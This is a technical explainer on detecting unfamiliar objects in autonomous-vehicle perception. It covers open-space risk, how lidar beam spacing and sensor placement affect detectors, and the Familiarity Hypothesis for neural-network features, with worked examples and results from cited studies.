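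Real measurements can produce both situations. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) give the example of a dataset of three iris species, plotted by petal and sepal length. If a classifier knows only the species versicolor and virginica, flowers of the third species, setosa, are obvious outliers because their petals are much shorter. If versicolor or virginica is the unknown species instead, Dietterich and Guyer expect these measurements to reveal most but not all of its flowers as outliers. The rest, like the carpet, would have measurements that fit a known class.

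### Equal features give equal scores

A better score can't solve the carpet problem if it uses the same two features. Let φ(a) be the features of a segment a, and let s be any OOD score computed from features alone. If φ(c) = φ(p) for a carpet c and a pedestrian p, then both get the same score, so no threshold on s can flag the carpet without also flagging the pedestrian.

*Proof.* Since φ(c) = φ(p), it follows that s(φ(c)) = s(φ(p)).
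Any threshold therefore gives the same answer for both.

The argument requires only that a pedestrian can be 1.6 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide. It applies to any score that depends only on height and width, whether that score is a distance, a probability or the output of a large neural network. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the carpet and the pedestrian would still have the same chance of setting off the alarm.

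Heavy overlap between the measurements of two kinds of object is nearly as bad as exact equality, which is rare in real objects. Suppose standing carpets vary in size as much as pedestrians do, with a mean of (1.6, 0.6). Even a detector given this distribution in advance could do no better than flag the shorter objects. To catch 95% of carpets, it would also have to flag about 87% of pedestrians.

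A detector can miss an object because its score is poor or because the features lack the necessary information. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) reports a way to separate these two causes. The test used small photographs of ten kinds of object, six treated as known classes and four as new ones. The features were learned by a neural network trained only on the six known classes, but the test would work just as well for hand-built features.

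A standard score had an AUROC of 0.776, meaning that a random new object scored higher than a random familiar one 77.6% of the time. The researchers then trained a second detector, the "oracle", on the same features, using labelled examples of both new and known objects. It reached 0.905, so the features contained information that the standard score did not use. When the researchers retrained the network on all ten classes and repeated the test, the AUROC rose to 0.987, so the original features also lacked some information that was present in the photographs.

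The oracle is useful for diagnosing the problem but not for fixing it, because it needs labelled examples of the objects that are supposed to be unknown. Its score only estimates how much information the features contain, since a different detector might extract more.

### Open-space risk

The mattress is an example of a problem that Scheirer and colleagues formalised as open-space risk. They observed that a support vector machine with a straight boundary divides the whole feature space in two, so it labels points however far they are from any training example. They call the region far from known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class there.

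For a single class such as "car", let f(x) = 1 wherever the classifier gives that label and 0 everywhere else. Open-space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space labelled "car", and S is a large ball that contains O and all the training examples of cars. The ratio is the share of the "car" region that is far from any known car.

The made-up classifier has a high open-space risk. To simplify the calculation, we can replace the ball with a rectangle of heights from 0 to 4 metres and widths from 0 to 3 metres, and count anything more than three standard deviations from the car mean as open space. About 82% of the area labelled "car" is then open space, although only about 1% of real cars have measurements that far from the mean. The mattress is in this 82%. A larger rectangle would give a higher percentage. Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as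 one of several possible definitions.

A classifier could reduce its open-space risk to zero by never labelling anything a car. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

The paper's own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first. The class then occupies the slab between them instead of everything on one side, and the program shifts both boundaries to balance the two risks. This removes a lot of open space, but the slab is still unbounded in the other directions. In the example, the boundary between cars and pedestrians depends mostly on width, so a slab that extends three standard deviations either side of the car mean would accept objects of roughly car width at almost any height, including the mattress. The distance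 test does better because it limits the "car" region in every direction.

Neither method helps with the carpet, because it isn't in open space. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) point out that the original definition of open space doesn't specify how to measure distance, or in which space. They argue for measuring it in feature space instead of between raw pixels. This makes the choice of features crucial, because an object can be far from every pedestrian in the original scan but only half a standard deviation from the average pedestrian in feature space.

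### What more features would cost

The program could measure more features. If it also measured the gap between a pedestrian's legs, it could distinguish the carpet from most people, though not from someone in a long coat. Two objects with equal features would still get the same label, but fewer pairs of objects would have equal features. If the program kept every coordinate of every point, it would discard nothing that the lidar had measured.

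More features can add the missing information, but designers have to choose them before they know which objects will turn up. Each extra feature also requires more data and leads to more false alarms.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. A distance test that allows for correlations between k features has to estimate k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances. This is 3 for height and width, 406 for the Touareg's 28 features and 10,440 for the 144 features of Thomas and colleagues. The Touareg team had only 109 labelled vehicles. Some classifiers, including the random forest that Thomas and colleagues used, don't need these estimates, but they don't provide a distance test either.

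Large datasets can also contain less variety than their size suggests. The 1.3 million point clouds in the Stanford collection come from about 14,000 tracks, so each tracked object appears about 93 times on average. These repeated views help the classifier recognise an object from different angles, but they add little information about how cars differ from one another.

Teichman's thesis, *User-trainable object recognition systems via group induction* (2014), states that accurate machine perception often requires hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled examples. Group induction instead combines 10 to 100 hand-labelled tracks with a large amount of unlabelled data. In the example on Stanford's *Papers and conference talks* page, a passenger in the back seat points out a few elliptical bikes and the car starts learning to recognise them. Adding a class this way takes much less labelling,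 but somebody has to notice the new kind of object first.

Extra features also increase false alarms, because familiar objects vary on every one of them. Suppose the program adds 142 features to height and width, all independent, and mattresses differ from cars only in height. The second assumption is harsh, since some of the new features would probably reflect a mattress's flatness, but it isolates the effect of irrelevant features.

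With two features, a real car's squared distance from the car mean averages 2, and the mattress's is 39. With 144 features, a real car's squared distance averages 144, with a standard deviation of about 17, and a mattress's averages about 181. A threshold that flags 1% of cars is then about 186, so the test misses nearly two in three mattresses. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of mattresses would flag about a quarter of all cars.

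Removing irrelevant features would solve this, but a feature that is irrelevant for one unfamiliar object may be the only one that distinguishes another from familiar objects. For example, the leg-gap measurement would help detect the carpet but not the mattress.

An insect classifier that Dietterich worked on gives an idea of the error rates in practice. It identified freshwater insects and similar small animals from photographs so that biologists could assess the health of streams. It was about 90% accurate on the 54 classes it knew, but there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect worldwide, and the samples could also contain leaves, small stones and rubbish. In 2011, the team made a simple estimate of how well it could separate new classes from the known 54, and found an equal error rate of 20%. This means that when the threshold is set so that the two error rates match, the classifier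 accepts one in five new specimens as familiar and rejects one in five familiar ones as new. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until the team had dealt with the new classes. If one roadside object in a thousand were of a new kind, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

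## How much does the analysis depend on the sensor's data layout?

A lidar measures distance only in certain directions, so the points it records on an object depend on the sensor as well as the object. The sensor's data layout includes the number of beams, the angles between them, their scan order and the sensor's position on the vehicle. A program tuned to one layout can misidentify familiar objects when the layout changes, and a sensor with a sparse layout can miss a small object.

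### How many rows hit an object

Suppose neighbouring beams are Δ radians apart. On an upright surface at distance R, their rows of points are about RΔ apart, so an object of height h receives h / (RΔ) rows on average. If this ratio is below one, it is the probability that a row hits the object, assuming every vertical position is equally likely.

For an object 30 centimetres high, a 64-beam lidar with an average spacing of 0.42 degrees and a 32-beam lidar with a spacing of 1.33 degrees compare as follows:

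| Spacing | Distance | Gap between rows | Rows on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42° | 20 m | 15 cm | 2, occasionally 3 |
| 0.42° | 50 m | 37 cm | 1 (82% of positions) or none |
| 1.33° | 20 m | 46 cm | 1 (65% of positions) or none |
| 1.33° | 50 m | 1.16 m | 1 (26% of positions) or none |

The 1.33 degrees matches the data sheet *HDL-32E* (2019) from Velodyne, which made both sensors. The 0.42 degrees is less exact. It matches *HDL-64E Datasheet*, which lists 64 equal steps across 26.8 degrees, but the manual for an earlier version, *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1*, gives two spacings. The upper 32 lasers of the S2 are a third of a degree apart and the lower 32 are half a degree apart. The upper lasers cover the distant road, so the rows there are 12 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 29 centimetres apart at 50 metres. With that spacing, at least one row would hit the 30-centimetre object at 50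 metres in nearly every position.

The number of beams therefore does not reliably indicate row spacing. Velodyne's *VLP-32C* (2019) describes another 32-beam lidar, whose rows are 0.33 degrees apart over part of its view. The 128-beam sensor that Nekrasov and colleagues used for STU covers 45 degrees vertically, so its rows are about 0.35 degrees apart if evenly spaced, which is no finer than the upper half of the older 64-beam sensor.

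On a flat road, the gaps also follow a fixed pattern. If the 32-beam lidar is 2 metres above the road, its first beam below the horizontal reaches the ground 86 metres ahead and its second 43 metres ahead. The first beam hits a 30-centimetre-high object between 86 and 73 metres away, then passes over it. No beam hits the object again until it is 43 metres away. At 72 kilometres an hour, the car takes 1.5 seconds to cover those 30 metres, and the lidar completes 15 scans without recording any points on the object. Shorter gaps follow until the object is about 14 metres away, after which at least one beam always hits it. Bumps and pitching would shift these distances, but a tracker would still have to connect a few brief sightings.

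### Which steps assume a particular layout

A spinning lidar samples much more densely along a row than between rows. At ten revolutions a second, the HDL-32E's points at 20 metres are about 6 centimetres apart along a row and 46 centimetres apart between rows. Shape features such as those of the Touareg use neighbours within half a metre. If rows are 1.33 degrees apart, neighbouring rows on an upright surface are more than half a metre apart beyond about 22 metres. All of a point's neighbours then lie on its own row, so the features describe something close to a line whether the object is a wall, a person or a refrigerator. If rows are 0.42 degrees apart, this happens only beyond about 68 metres.

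Other steps depend on the layout too:

- **Neighbour search:** The range-image method of Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss looks for neighbours in the next row and column, so it needs a sensor that produces rows and columns.
- **Clustering radii:** A radius that joins the rows of one sensor can be too short for another.
- **Point counts and density:** Half as many rows means roughly half as many points on the same object.
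- **Measured height:** A program that subtracts the lowest point from the highest underestimates height by up to one row at each end. At 20 metres, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall measures 1.47 or 1.61 metres with the 0.42-degree spacing, but 0.93 or 1.39 metres with the 1.33-degree spacing.
- **Intensity:** Sensors put the strength of the returning light on different scales, so a threshold for "shiny" on one may mean little on another.
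- **Voxel size:** Many neural networks divide space into small cubes called voxels. With 10-centimetre voxels, a person 20 metres from the 32-beam sensor becomes a stack of thin slices with three or four empty layers between them.
- **Mounting height:** A program may expect the road at a fixed distance below the sensor. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares lidars on cars, drones and four-legged robots. Most points lie slightly below the sensor on a car, far below it on a drone, and above it on a four-legged robot.

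Some lidars don't produce rows. Certain Livox models scan in a non-repeating pattern, so a point has no "next row". A program that forces these points into a grid leaves some cells empty and puts several points in others.

Merging scans from several lidars causes a similar problem. The formula for the angle β, which is used to decide whether two points belong together, holds only if both beams started from the same place. If the program converts the merged points to a range image and keeps only the nearest point in each cell, it loses some of the points gained by merging. Merging successive scans from one lidar puts more points on stationary objects but smears moving ones. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second moves half a metre between scans, so three merged scans make the bicycle look a metre longer.

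Moving a sensor can make a program fail even if the sensor stays the same. Lowering it from 2 metres to 1 halves the distance at which each beam reaches the road, and tilting it changes which beams cover which distances. Either change would move road points away from the usual positions a model learned in training.

Cameras have the same difficulty in a milder form. With an ideal lens, an object of height h at distance Z covers f h / Z pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. The STU car has cameras that produce images 1,928 pixels wide, some with 60-degree lenses and others with 120-degree lenses. A 30-centimetre object 50 metres away is about 10 pixels tall through the 60-degree lens and 3 through the 120-degree lens. Lower resolution has the same effect as a shorter focal length, and a higher viewpoint shows more of an object's top and less of its side. *MDT3D* (2023), a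 paper on training lidar detectors with several datasets, still describes images as broadly consistent from camera to camera, unlike lidar scans.

### From SemanticKITTI to STU

Nekrasov and colleagues trained the neural network Mask4Former-3D on 64-beam scans from SemanticKITTI, then tested it on 128-beam STU scenes without anomalies. They measured panoptic quality, which multiplies the average overlap of correctly matched segments by an F1 score for finding the segments. The model scored 61.9 on SemanticKITTI and 42.8 on STU. After the team added training data from the same vehicle setup as STU, the STU score rose to 52.7 and the SemanticKITTI score fell to 60.7.

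These averages understate the initial drop, because the STU score covers only 14 of SemanticKITTI's 19 classes. The model's SemanticKITTI average for those 14 classes was 67.1, so it lost about 24 points instead of 19. A second model, Mask-PLS, fell from 59.9 to 39.6. Its score for cars dropped from 94 to 79, but its score for trucks fell from 83 to below 2, and its score for tree trunks fell from 53 to below 2. The STU scores come from a single recorded sequence, so the results for rarer classes may depend on only a few objects.

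The number of beams can't explain the whole drop, because the place and the labelling changed too. *MDT3D* lists four sources of difference between lidar datasets: the sensor, the geography, the weather, and how people define and label the classes. KITTI's streets are in Karlsruhe, and a different team recorded and labelled STU. The extra training data doesn't separate these causes either, because it came from the same vehicle setup and included a sequence from streets much like those in the test.

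Nekrasov and colleagues call the gap between the datasets small. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, call it severe and attribute it to the sensor's resolution. Their standard network, trained only on SemanticKITTI, averaged 65.0% overlap with the true labels on SemanticKITTI scans with a few objects added, but only 36.8% on STU.

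The loss is considerable, but resolution is unlikely to explain all of it. The two sensors probably have similar row spacing on the distant road, and both produce roughly 100,000 points per scan.

### Studies that change only the sensor

*LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) isolates the sensor's effect by simulating the same scenes with six different lidars. The simulation placed computer models of cars, trucks, pedestrians, bicyclists and motorcyclists in detailed scans of real streets, then calculated which points each lidar would record from a height of 2 metres. Each sensor had 7,000 scans for training and 7,000 for testing.

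The team scored detectors by average precision (AP), which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. For a detector called CenterPoint, the mean AP over the five classes was:

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 32 beams | 51.2 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

The 64-beam detector scored 36 points lower on 32-beam data. A detector trained on 32 beams scored 56.9 on 32-beam data, so about 21 of those points reflect the poorer data and the other 15 reflect the mismatch between training and test data.

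The detector trained on 16-beam scans did much worse on denser data. Its score fell from 47.6 to 17.4 on 64-beam scans, and its AP for pedestrians fell from 34 to 5, even though each pedestrian had more points. Fang and colleagues state that detectors trained at low resolution do about as well at high resolution. Their table roughly supports this for a move from 32 beams to 64, but not from 16 to 64. They suggest that the detectors learn how the points are distributed instead of the structure of the object, and the 16-beam result fits this well.

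The number of beams mattered less than their angles. Detectors lost almost no performance when moved between the 64-beam sensor and a 40-beam one, which the team attributes to the two sensors' similar spread of vertical angles. The 64-beam CenterPoint scored 62.2 on a simulated Livox setup, compared with 41.9 on 32 beams. A different scan pattern can therefore reduce performance less than missing rows do, although the Livox setup combined six units and may have put more points on each object.

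The effect was smaller on real roads than in the simulation, where training on the matching sensor raised CenterPoint's AP on 32 beams by 36%. Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, mounted two kinds of lidar on one car and recorded with both at once over 7,800 kilometres in six European countries. They trained one copy of the same network on each sensor's data. On either sensor, the network trained on that sensor's data had an AP only 6–7% higher than the other network.

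The hardware may explain much of this difference. The lower-resolution sensor in the road study was the VLP-32C, which has closely spaced rows in part of its view, and the car carried several units of each kind. Even so, the type of sensor mattered as well as the number of points. The network trained on low-resolution data needed an average of 70 points per object to find half of the objects in that data, while the network trained on high-resolution data needed 98 to find half of the same objects.

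### Moving the sensors

In *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied only the positions of four 16-beam lidars on a car's roof, recording the same traffic in a driving simulator and retraining the detectors for each arrangement. One detector's average precision for cars was 38.5 with the lidars stacked in the centre and 48.3 with them in a line. In *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on labelling individual points, and one model's average overlap with the correct labels ranged from 58.5% to 66.5%.

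Both teams retrained for each arrangement, so these differences show how useful each arrangement's data is, not how moving a sensor after training affects detection. The best arrangement also depended on the object. In the earlier study, most detectors found cars best with a pyramid arrangement, but found vans and cyclists best with a trapezoid.

This is a reason to be cautious about optimising placement for known classes. When Li and colleagues searched for the best arrangement for detection, they scored candidates on cars and merged everything else into one class. An arrangement chosen this way may work poorly for detecting a bucket on the road. It may also work poorly in bad weather. Their optimised arrangement for labelling points was the best of eight in clear conditions for the model above, but the worst in simulated snow.

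More recent work has looked at larger changes of position. *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) reports that detectors trained on data from cars perform substantially worse on drones or four-legged robots. These platforms also move differently. In *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection*, cars roll and pitch by less than 5 degrees, so training data from cars includes few tilted scenes.

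### Unfamiliar objects at 32, 40 and 64 beams

The studies so far tested only known classes. Mosco and colleagues built three test sets with unfamiliar objects, each set from a different lidar. They checked 29 kinds of object, including bathtubs, pianos and tents, against the training data, then inserted computer models of them into real scans.

For each object, the program covers the surface densely with points and places the object on the road. It then converts the scene to a range image with one row per lidar beam and keeps only the nearest point in each cell. This gives the object the same row pattern as the rest of the scan and removes real points that the object would hide. The program then calculates each point's intensity from the material, the distance and the angle at which the beam meets the surface. This method is more realistic than pasting in a complete 3D model, but the objects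 are still synthetic.

The team trained detectors separately for each sensor. The table shows results for scans with at most one inserted object. LIDO, the team's own detector, compares a point's learned features with those of the known classes. The ensemble combines three separately trained networks.

| Test set | Beams | Scans | LIDO AUROC | LIDO AP | Ensemble AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-OoD | 32 | 6,019 | 89.3 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
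| SemanticPOSS-OoD | 40 | 500 | 91.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | 64 | 4,071 | 93.4 | 10.6 | 6.2 |

LIDO's AUROC rises with the number of beams, but its AP doesn't, and the ensemble had its best AP on the sparsest sensor. Mosco and colleagues attribute LIDO's weaker results on nuScenes to low resolution. That may be right, but the three datasets also differ in their streets, classes and amount of training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution. A better test would insert the same piano into the same scene and sample the whole scene with 32, 40 and 64 rows.

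### False alarms without a new object

Replacing a sensor causes a covariate shift, because the classes stay the same. An OOD detector may still flag familiar objects as new kinds of object, because they no longer match its training data.

Suppose a detector checks how many rows hit an object at a given distance. As in the earlier example, pedestrians have a mean height of 1.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. At 20 metres, the 0.42-degree sensor hits a pedestrian with 11.6 rows on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The 1.33-degree sensor hits an average pedestrian with only 3.7 rows, which is 5.8 standard deviations below the first sensor's mean. A detector calibrated on the 0.42-degree sensor, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, would therefore flag practically every pedestrian at that distance as unfamiliar when used with the 1.33-degree sensor.

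The operator could stop these alarms by raising the threshold to 7. But the mattress in the earlier example was only 6.3 standard deviations from the nearest class, so the detector would also miss objects that unusual.

LIDO needed a similar adjustment. Part of its score depends on the length of a point's feature vector, which should be long for familiar objects and short for anomalies, and a setting r determines what counts as short. When Mosco and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on STU, raising r from 1 to 5 increased AP on STU's validation scenes from 18.9 to 27.5. They suggest that the change of sensor altered the vectors' lengths. Measuring AP requires labelled anomalies from the new sensor, which someone fitting a new lidar to a car may not have.

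These results don't show how many extra false alarms a new sensor causes, because the scenes changed along with the sensor. To test this directly, researchers could train an OOD detector on the 64-beam scans in LiDAR-CS, run it on the 32-beam versions of the same streets, and count the alarms on ordinary cars and pedestrians.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to resample the training data. Fang and colleagues removed rows from their 64-beam scans until the remaining rows matched those of the target sensor, then trained on the thinned scans. For the PV-RCNN detector, this raised mean AP on 32 beams from 39.9 to 52.3, compared with 53.5 for training on real target data. On 16 beams, it raised mean AP from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with 46.3 for real target data. Resampling recovered about nine-tenths of the loss from the mismatch in both cases. Two other methods, which adjust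 for differences in object size between datasets, gained at most half a point because the objects were the same size in the training and target data.

Resampling requires knowing the new sensor's layout, and it works best from dense to sparse. Removing rows is easy, but a program that adds rows has to estimate what lay between the measured ones. It could fill in the side of a car based on training examples, but it has none for an unfamiliar object. Resampling also can't recover a bucket that no beam hit.

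A second approach is to make the features less dependent on the layout. A program can multiply the row count by the row spacing to estimate height in metres, measure height from the road instead of from the sensor, and convert intensity to estimated reflectivity. These corrections remove systematic differences but not the uncertainty from sparse data. At 20 metres, three rows from the 32-beam sensor could come from an object between about 0.9 and 1.9 metres tall.

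Fang and colleagues conclude that neural networks that work directly on points are more tied to a sensor's layout than those that use a grid of voxels, and they single out PointRCNN, a point-based detector, as especially sensitive to a change of sensor. Their results are more mixed. When they moved detectors from 16 beams to 64, PointRCNN's score fell only from 37.5 to 33.4, while CenterPoint's started higher and fell to 17.4. Though more stable in this test, PointRCNN was the least accurate of the five detectors when trained and tested on 64 beams.

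Training on data from many sensors is a third option. The winning team in the cross-platform part of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) trained on diverse datasets, converted scans to a standard viewpoint, and stabilised the output during use. Changing the viewpoint can correct for tilt and height, but it can't recover surfaces the sensor never measured. Combining datasets also means reconciling their classes. *MDT3D* notes that one large dataset separates cars from trucks while another has a single vehicle class.

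Wider training can also make an OOD detector miss unfamiliar objects. If the detector learns from both the 32-beam and the 64-beam sensor, it will accept pedestrians who span only four rows at 20 metres as normal, because the 32-beam sensor records them that way. On the 64-beam sensor, an object that spans four rows at that distance is only about 60 centimetres tall, so the detector might accept a piece of debris that it would have flagged before the wider training. If the model also received the row spacing as an input, it could learn to tell the two cases apart.

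*Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* uses self-training, which avoids the need for manual labels from the new platform. A detector trained on data from the old platform predicts labels for scans from the new one, then trains on those predictions over repeated rounds. This can work well for known classes, but it could make unfamiliar objects harder to find. If the detector confidently labels a mattress "car", the mattress becomes a training example of a car, and the retrained detector is even less likely to flag it as unfamiliar.

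## Do learned features remove the difficulty?

A neural network learns its features from examples, so it can find useful patterns that no designer thought to measure. But the examples usually come only from the known classes, and they contain no information about which properties would distinguish a new kind of object. This limits learned features much as it limits hand-built ones.

### What training rewards

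A typical image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of feature values z₁, z₂, and so on, often several hundred of them. The final layer then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give every known class k a score, called a logit:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ.

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together to raise the probability of the correct class on labelled examples.

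Suppose the known classes are pedestrians, cars and poles. A feature that responds to the gap between a person's legs would help separate pedestrians from poles. But if height and width already do that, learning the feature would barely improve the network's class probabilities, so the network may never learn it. A roll of carpet standing on end could then have nearly the same learned features as a pedestrian, and no score computed from those features could separate the two.

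Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. A Mahalanobis detector using these learned features separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

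A network can confidently mislabel a new object even when it doesn't resemble a known one. When the team trained a small network on only cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The network had learned whatever separates trucks from cars, and the dogs fell on the truck side.

### Confidence far from the training data

In the earlier made-up classifier, the odds of "car" rose as an object's measurements moved further from those of any real car. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves similarly. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

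The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line, which cannot leave one of these regions and later return to it, because the regions are convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
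3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, so its probability approaches one.

For example, if two classes have logits that differ by 0.5α, the leading class has a probability of 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The result holds for almost every input, provided no two classes have the same vₖ in the last region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

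With random noise as input, the median α needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits.

The theorem does not apply directly to cameras or lidar, because pixel values and lidar readings have limits and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. However, when the team forced the scaled noise back into the valid range for images, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

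To address this, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. In the stronger version, the program first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible about it, then trained the network on the altered image. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes, average confidence stayed at 76.4%. Training on noise helped with inputs that look nothing like a photograph, but not with these photographs of new kinds of object.

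### The Familiarity Hypothesis

A sofa on the road has ordinary brightness and size, so it doesn't resemble an image scaled up by a factor of eight, but it may lack many of the patterns the network's features respond to. Several research groups have found that new kinds of object tend to produce smaller feature values than familiar ones. They have also found that a simple detector that flags an image when its highest logit is low works about as well as more elaborate ones.

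Dietterich and Guyer connect these findings in their Familiarity Hypothesis. They propose that the simple detector works mainly because the image lacks familiar features, rather than because the network has detected anything new.

In one experiment, a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes was tested on all ten. An image from a known class had about 10 features with values above 1, while an image from a new class had about 6. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so fewer active features usually mean a lower logit.

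The new images also lay mostly near the centre of the feature space, because training had pulled the known classes outwards into six separate groups. This may be one reason looking for outliers works poorly here. On this kind of split, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the highest logit. Dietterich and Guyer's own explanation is that the Mahalanobis detector weights features the same way for every class, while each logit depends mostly on the features that matter for its class.

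### The blurring experiment

A class's logit can be low because the features that count towards the class are weak, or because features that count against it are strong. The Familiarity Hypothesis would be wrong if new objects got low logits mostly because they activated features that count against every known class, since the network would then be detecting something that did not belong.

To find out which features were responsible, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They chose eight known classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and seven new ones: bottles, buses, cars, cats, motorbikes, sofas and television monitors. Since PASCAL VOC is small, they added about 295,000 photographs of the known classes from ImageNet to the training data.

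For each test photograph, they made a copy with the object heavily blurred and the background left sharp. If blurring the objects of a class lowered a feature's average value by more than 0.02, they called the feature a "presence" feature for that class. If blurring raised the average by more than 0.02, they called it an "absence" feature. They then divided both groups by whether the feature's weight for the class was positive or negative.

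The table covers the new photograph that the detector scored as most unusual. It shows how much each type lowered the logit of the predicted class, compared with the average for known images of that class.

| Feature type | Effect of blurring | Weight | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Value falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Value rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Value falls | Negative | 0.130 |
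| Positive absence | Value rises | Positive | 0.050 |

Positive presence features account for about 83% of the total. One such feature might respond to fur and count towards the class "dog". Negative absence features also fit the expected pattern, since they are normally weak when the object is present. Features that respond to an object and count against the class contribute almost nothing.

The pattern was similar across all 857 new images, where positive presence features caused nearly all the variation in the detector's score. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but blurring left each object's outline in place, so the test may have missed features that depend only on the outline. The detector was also weak on these photographs, with an AUROC of 0.671.

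The detector missed the new images with the highest logits. In these images, positive presence features contributed more to the predicted class than they did in an average known image. The network's features responded to these unfamiliar objects as if they were good examples of a familiar class.

### Familiar parts and hidden objects

The hypothesis implies two kinds of error. To illustrate them, suppose a network has five features for "car": wheels, a windscreen, headlights, a number plate and painted metal. Each feature has the value 1 if that part is visible and 0 if not, and a weight of 2. A whole car then scores 10, and the detector flags anything that scores below 5.

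A bumper lying in the road, with its headlights, number plate and paint intact, scores 6, so the detector accepts it as familiar, even though loose vehicle parts are common road debris. A real car parked behind a van, with only one wheel and some painted metal in view, scores 4, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold to 7 would catch the bumper but flag more partly hidden cars. Lowering it to 3 would accept the hidden car but still miss the bumper.

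To test the second kind of error, Dietterich and Guyer used blurred photographs, which they treated as an extreme case of hidden objects. When they replaced the sharp images of known objects with blurred ones, the AUROC for telling known objects from new ones fell from 0.671 to 0.540. The effect may be smaller on roads, where most hidden objects are only partly covered.

They also point out that a familiar object can mask a new one in the same image. If a mattress leans against the car in the example, the mattress activates none of the five features and the score stays at 10. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, but this depends on segmentation, which often merges small objects with larger neighbours.

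More varied training helps a network detect unfamiliar objects. On CIFAR-100, Dietterich and Guyer compared a network trained on 10 known classes with one trained on the same 10 plus 80 others. They used only the logits of the 10 known classes to detect images from 10 new classes. The extra training classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although images from the new classes still activated fewer features than images from the known ones.

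The remaining limitation of learned features has been compared to a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised kittens surrounded by either vertical or horizontal stripes. The cats later responded to a rod held parallel to the stripes they had grown up with, but ignored it when it was turned the other way.

### Information that the logits discard

A network may have learned features that respond to a new object even though its highest logit does not reflect them. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) explains this with its "attenuation hypothesis". A feature useful for recognising birds may have a weight near zero for "car". If a new object strongly activates the bird feature but otherwise resembles a car, the small weight keeps most of this evidence out of the "car" logit.

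The COSTARR method keeps the features both before and after the final layer multiplies them by the weights. It compares the two sets with their averages for the predicted class, then combines the result with the logit. In one chosen example, the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to a class had an average logit only 9% lower than known images of that class, but an average COSTARR score 43% lower.

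Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unknown images came from several collections, including NINCO, which was designed to exclude ImageNet classes. They measured accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown images, with the threshold fixed beforehand. On NINCO, COSTARR reached 78.8% with a large network called Hiera-H, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier method. With another network, ConvNeXtV2-H, accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 75.6%.

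Combining both sets of features also improved some networks only slightly. On a related measure, Hiera-H scored 0.809 on NINCO with the original features alone and 0.812 with the full method. Rabinowitz and colleagues found the overall improvement statistically significant, but these figures suggest that the original features already contained most of the useful information.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also question how general Dietterich and Guyer's observations are. PostMax, the best earlier method, relies on unknown images having larger feature values than known ones, the opposite of what Dietterich and Guyer found. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern. Counting active features may therefore work for one network and fail for another.

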